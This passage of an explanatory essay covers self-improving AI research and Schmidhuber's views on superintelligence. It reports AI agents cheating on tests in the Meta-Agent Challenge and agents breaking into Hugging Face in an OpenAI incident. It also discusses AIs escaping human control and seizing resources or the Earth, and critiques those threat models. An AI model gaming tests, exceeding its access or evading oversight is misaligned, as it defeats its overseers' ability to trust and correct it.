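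*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the evidence behind each edit by letting an agent compare its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another line. With a small open model from the Qwen family, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The resulting software reached 96.9% when connected to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Part of the advance over 2025 came from better language models, since even the starting score was well above the DGM's final 30.7%.

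Cost remains an obstacle. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full SWE-bench run with newer models costs about $13,000, most of it for testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) tries to reduce such costs by scoring proposed edits before running them.

### What tests leave out

A proof in the 2003 design covers the machine's whole remaining lifetime, including situations it has never met, while a test covers only a sample. With 60 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves a score by about six percentage points in either direction. Choosing the best of many agents adds to the error, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full set.

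AI agents can also cheat on tests. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked AI agents to build other agents and marked some runs as cheating. Even so, the AI-built agents rarely matched those built by people, and none fully surpassed the human-built baseline on SWE-bench. One defence is to keep the deciding test secret. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites AIDE<sup>2</sup>, which accepts a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

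Safety is harder to test, because nobody can write a test for every kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property people care about, repeated self-improvement could make the system worse in that respect with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour.

Still, tests have produced working self-improvers, while the Gödel machine remains a design. A system that relies on tests also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because it changes itself without first proving that its successor's reasoning is sound.

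### How much AI research AI now does

All the programs described so far are research prototypes. The companies that build the leading models are also using AI to develop AI, on a far larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes as a result. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month.

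Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some companies use the term for any work by AI that helps build better AI, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, takes the stricter view. In June 2026, shortly before joining OpenAI, he told Der Spiegel that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) quotes Yang's conclusion that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

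This helps explain why the DGM and its successors began with programming, where a test can show whether a solution works. A new idea about how to train a model may take weeks and a lot of computing to check. Anthropic's figure, published about three months after Yang spoke, addresses only part of his objection. It shows Claude doing long pieces of research, but people still give the instruction and supervise the result.

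Clune is more optimistic. He told Schlak in July 2026 that solutions existed for all the obstacles and only needed refining. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, or by mid-2031. He also has a stake in the outcome through his start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised more than $650 million.

Schmidhuber expects AI to overcome the remaining barriers. In his September 2026 note, he wrote that software-based RSI "has become practical", but that "full RSI" would also require self-improving hardware in the physical world. He told Der Spiegel that once robots can operate the tools and machines that only people can operate now, they can build more and better robots. The result would be a "civilization of machines" able to copy and improve itself.

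He has a point about dependence, because a program that can't make chips or power stations needs people who can. But a machine doesn't need to make its own hardware to become smarter than Schmidhuber, because a self-improving program could use the faster computers people are already building.

On 24 September 2026 Sakana AI announced that Schmidhuber was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) credits his 1987 thesis with directly shaping the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also says he will help guide the company's new RSI Lab, whose aims include AI that can act in the physical world. Schmidhuber, 63, is keeping his existing posts and will travel to Tokyo regularly.

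## Why Schmidhuber welcomes machines smarter than people

Unlike many researchers who expect self-improving AI, Schmidhuber isn't afraid of it, although he expects it to outgrow human control and doubts that anyone could prevent this. His published case begins by trying to work out when it would happen.

### A date near 2040

Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, listed what he considered the main turning points since modern humans began to spread from Africa. The gaps between them seemed to halve each time. He counted back in lifetimes of 80 years from a final point that he called Omega, and the pattern worked if Omega fell around 2040. Some of his entries, converted into dates, look like this:

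| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | First spacecraft and commercial computers |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a brain |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Perhaps runaway self-improvement |

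After 2030 the gaps between entries would be 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, so the list would have infinitely many entries, all before 2040. For the 2030 entry, Schmidhuber asked whether practical Gödel machines would by then set off an evolution of "superminds".

He also gave two reasons to distrust the list. First, he wanted to witness Omega and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he might be picking out patterns that suited him. Second, people and history books may give as much space to the last 10 years as to the 20 before that and the 40 before those. If so, important events always seem to speed up towards the present, and a historian in 1500 would have found history converging soon after 1500.

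The list is loose enough to make this the likelier explanation. Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10%, which puts the entry at eight lifetimes between roughly 1336 and 1464. But it includes the Mongol Empire, which was largest in the late 13th century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. With so many events to choose from, a patient reader could probably fit other final dates too.

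His forecasts based on hardware are easier to check. In 2006 he expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster per decade. By 2017 he was using a slower trend, with computing becoming ten times cheaper every five years, or 100 times per decade. Over 25 years, the first rate gives a factor of about 30 million and the second a factor of 100,000. In a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG, he estimated that the human cortex had 100,000 times more connections than a typical artificial network. At the slower rate, networks of that size would become affordable by 2041. He had already reached nearly the same date by a different method, though the number of connections is a poor measure of what a network can do.

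Schmidhuber has been vaguer about when machines will surpass people at everything. In 2017 he told Deutsche Telekom that AI could not yet match a crow or a monkey, and that doing so would take at least a couple more years but not many decades. In his 2024 talk, he said that AI superior to people at basically everything could still take "months, if not years". He added that no robot could yet do what a twelve-year-old can do with a football.

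### Control and the friendly machine

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity*, a long analysis of Good's intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber replied in *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012) that work on self-improving AI had already gone well beyond what many philosophers and futurists knew. He wanted them to discuss the new results instead of the old topics.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a June 2011 email interview with LessWrong, the interviewer asked how likely an AI of human level or below was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered that the probability was high for the next few decades, mainly because some of his group's own work "seems to be almost there". His first example was the Gödel machine. It remains a design, but the forecast may still come true in another way.

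Schmidhuber made his clearest statement about control in the same interview. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out at "Low for the next few months", which leaves open the risk in later decades. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should first learn to make AI provably friendly, he quoted one of his own papers, which said that attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed".

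Schmidhuber argues that somebody will publish the code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any utility function. He expects many users to then give it many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will decide which of these AIs multiply and dominate. One group could build a perfectly friendly machine, but somebody else could still build a different one. The Gödel machine's rule on changing goals would not help, since it protects bad goals too.

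One LessWrong reader agreed with the argument but added a conclusion Schmidhuber had left out, that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. Secrecy might only delay its spread, since others could rediscover it, but the delay would be valuable if people used it to prepare.

Another reader saw a contradiction. If an AI can go from human level to far beyond it within days, the first one to do so might take over before it has any competitors, and the world of many competing AIs would never arrive. A third reader replied that an AI without physical means might run into practical obstacles. Schmidhuber's later emphasis on robots and factories supports that reply, but it also makes his claim about speed less convincing, because robots can't build a new industrial base within days.

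### Frogs and ants

Schmidhuber gave BCG a reason not to worry about superintelligent AIs even if nobody can guarantee they will be friendly. He said most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, because they share goals and can therefore cooperate or compete. Politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, so, he argued, superintelligent AIs will be interested mainly in one another.

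This answers the worry about hostility, but indifference can also be dangerous. People have destroyed many habitats without any interest in the frogs that lived there. A company that drains a marsh, for example, wants the land and has no reason to stop for the frogs.

The argument has a further weakness. Schmidhuber says that beings also pay attention to their competitors, and people and AIs would compete for electricity, land and computer chips, at least in the early years. An AI would have reason to pay attention to people who could switch it off or build a rival to it, even if they had little in common with it.

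Ants are his other example. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and he told BCG that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. The best count shows that he was right about their numbers but overestimated their weight. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million per person, and that their bodies contain about a fifth as much carbon as those of all people.

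A factor of five doesn't ruin the comparison, since ants are clearly thriving, but the choice of animal matters more. Ants are tiny, breed fast and need little that people want, while humans are large, breed slowly and use a great deal of land and energy. In those respects people resemble other large mammals, which have done much worse than ants. According to the same census, ants outweigh all wild birds and wild mammals combined. The success of ants as a group also doesn't protect each colony. A builder who pours concrete over a nest can destroy the colony without endangering ants in general.

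### Room in space

Schmidhuber answers the problem of the marsh by predicting that the machines will mostly live elsewhere. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), an interview with the Chinese technology publication Jazzyear, he pointed out that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Space is hostile to humans but suits properly designed robots. He expects self-copying machines to spread to other planets and the asteroid belt, and the solar system's economy to grow billions of times larger than it is now. The machines would then settle the galaxy and, over tens of billions of years, the rest of the visible universe.

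He is right about the energy. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation of machines would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Whether the machines would accept even that small loss depends on their goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, among them acquiring resources. An AI built to cure diseases and one built to calculate digits of pi could both do more with extra energy and matter. Either would have a reason to take the Earth's share too, unless its goals included some concern for life on Earth.

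In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) consider superintelligent machines "very likely" to have the wrong goals, and expect human extinction if anyone builds them with anything like present methods. Besides the argument about resources, that conclusion requires that training usually fails to instil concern for people and that the machines become powerful enough to act on their goals. Schmidhuber's point about space does not address either of these claims.

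His own reasoning from 2011 also counts against him here. If competition for resources decides which AIs dominate, an AI that leaves a usable planet untouched gives its rivals an advantage. Timing is another difficulty, because the machines would start on Earth and need mines, power stations and launch sites there before they could use the asteroids. People would be most in their way during that period.

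Schmidhuber has suggested one reason why AIs might value people. In the 2024 talk he predicted that artificial scientists would be "super interested" in how they had emerged from human civilisation. But good records might satisfy that interest without living people. And by his own theory of curiosity, the AIs would lose interest once people no longer surprised them.

### Buyers and competitors

For the nearer future, Schmidhuber expects the market to favour AI that helps people. In the 2024 talk he estimated that about 5% of AI research goes into improving weapons and 95% into making human lives easier. He argued that companies compete to sell AI and people buy only what they think is good for them, which creates a "tremendous bias" towards good AI. His examples from his own work were a 2012 contest to detect dangerous cells in breast tissue, which his team's network won, and phone translation.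 On his first trips to China he had to show taxi drivers a picture of his hotel, but now a driver can hold up a phone that translates.

The argument explains much about today's products, though buyers can be wrong about what is good for them, and a product can please its buyer while harming somebody else. Its main limit is that market pressure works in people's favour only while they have money to spend, and most people earn theirs by working. Schmidhuber expects people to keep inventing "luxury jobs", which mostly involve dealing with other people, and notes that countries with many robots have low unemployment. But those robots replaced only some kinds of work. Once machines can do nearly all work, many people might depend on owning shares in the machines or on payments from the state.

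In the Jazzyear interview, Schmidhuber also predicts "enormous commercial pressure" to build hardware that copies itself, because its owners will become very rich. Such machines would mine their own materials and repair their own factories. The market would then have helped create an economy that could run without human customers.

He also takes comfort in falling prices, which should spread AI to everybody instead of a few big companies. Cheaper computing gives people more of it, but it doesn't make them equal. If one company has a million times another's budget, it can buy a million times as much computing at any price. Cheap AI also reaches people who want to do harm.

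A variety of competing AIs would not necessarily protect people either, because people could be harmed whichever AI won. People would be safer only if some of the AIs were both on their side and strong enough to matter, so making AIs friendly would be important after all.

Schmidhuber accepts that some people will misuse AI. Humanity can't prevent this, he said in 2024, because there is no "us", only eight billion different opinions. Armies already use AI in drones, and each power fears that its rivals will gain an advantage if it stops. He worries more about hydrogen bombs, which can destroy civilisation without any AI. That comparison is fair for the AI weapons of 2024, but it has little to do with machines that pursue goals of their own. His argument that humanity is too divided to prevent misuse also seems inconsistent with his 2006 list of turning points, which includes rival powers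 dismantling most of the most destructive weapons after the Cold War, even though they didn't share one opinion.

When Jazzyear suggested that AI leaves no room for trial and error, Schmidhuber compared the idea to giving up having children because one of them might become a serial killer. He said people should instead raise both babies and AIs to be friendly and rational. Upbringing may well help, but a machine far more capable than everyone around it would not have the limits of a dangerous child, who grows up slowly among millions of other people with similar abilities and can't make copies of themselves.

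### Good for whom?

Schmidhuber makes two separate optimistic claims about AI, each about a different period. He says that AI is good for people, and that it is a worthy next step for the universe, whatever becomes of people.

Schmidhuber expects AI to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier in the near future. He promises people much less in the long run. He expects that they will be unable to follow the machines into space and will carry on with their own affairs while smarter beings do other things. He has given reasons why the machines might ignore people, but he hasn't described anything that would make them do so.

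Schmidhuber's long-run enthusiasm is about the universe. In 2017 he told Deutsche Telekom that people would no longer be at the summit of creation, and that they should be delighted to take part in the universe's next step towards greater complexity. He gave this step as his reason for not worrying. In 2024 he compared the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago. His lack of worry doesn't follow from this, because a person can find the spread of intelligence through the galaxy magnificent and still worry about what happens to their grandchildren.

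Greater complexity isn't obviously good either. It may matter, for instance, whether the machines would experience anything. Schmidhuber believes that his lab has had simple conscious machines since 1991. In his account, one network learns a model of the world, which comes to include the machine itself. When another network uses that model to plan, the machine is thinking about itself. This explains how a machine can represent itself, but not why it would feel anything.

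In 2011 Schmidhuber went further, asking which values are "good" and answering that the survivors would decide in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values. This may be right as a prediction about which values will be popular, but it isn't reassuring, because it would apply just as well to a future in which the survivors had killed everyone else.

### Hinton, Bengio and Jordan in 2026

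Schmidhuber's opponents in his disputes over credit include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known neural network researchers. But the three have surprisingly similar views on what self-improving AI could become.

More than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on the intelligence explosion on 28 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers. The researchers expect benefits such as earlier medical cures, but warn that AI could change society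 faster than people can adapt, weaken checks on power, and escape human control, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction.

Schmidhuber also expects machines to improve themselves and people to lose control of them, but he welcomes the result and doubts that governments could stop it.

Hinton can fear disaster from AI without thinking it likely. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an El País interview of 21 October, Alpañés (2026) quotes his estimate of a 1% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as earlier suggesting much higher figures, 10% over 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50% for the existential threat. Figures that change this much are impressions rather than measurements. But even a 1% chance of losing all eight billion people alive equals 80 million deaths on average.

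Hinton also told El País that he partly regrets his life's work. The same month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November, he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave further warnings at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field (2026) described in *'Sock puppets'* as a three-year alarm about AI outsmarting human control.

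Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now working in Paris, rejects the forecast that Schmidhuber and Hinton share. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview published in Libération on 4 October, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He summarised Hinton's argument as claiming that researchers have understood how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and make many copies, and will get exponential growth by pooling what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He blamed that summer's OpenAI incident, in which AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, on bad engineering.

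His criticism is a useful warning against Schmidhuber's comparison of artificial networks with the cortex. It is less effective against the September paper, whose argument is based on the amount of AI research that AI already does. A machine needn't work like a brain to design a better machine. Bad engineering is also a poor reason for calm, because the same companies are building the next, more capable systems.

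Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by late November OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Schmidhuber would presumably object that such an agreement binds only those who sign it. He had told Schlak in July that self-improving AI has only two limits, the speed of light and the available computing power.
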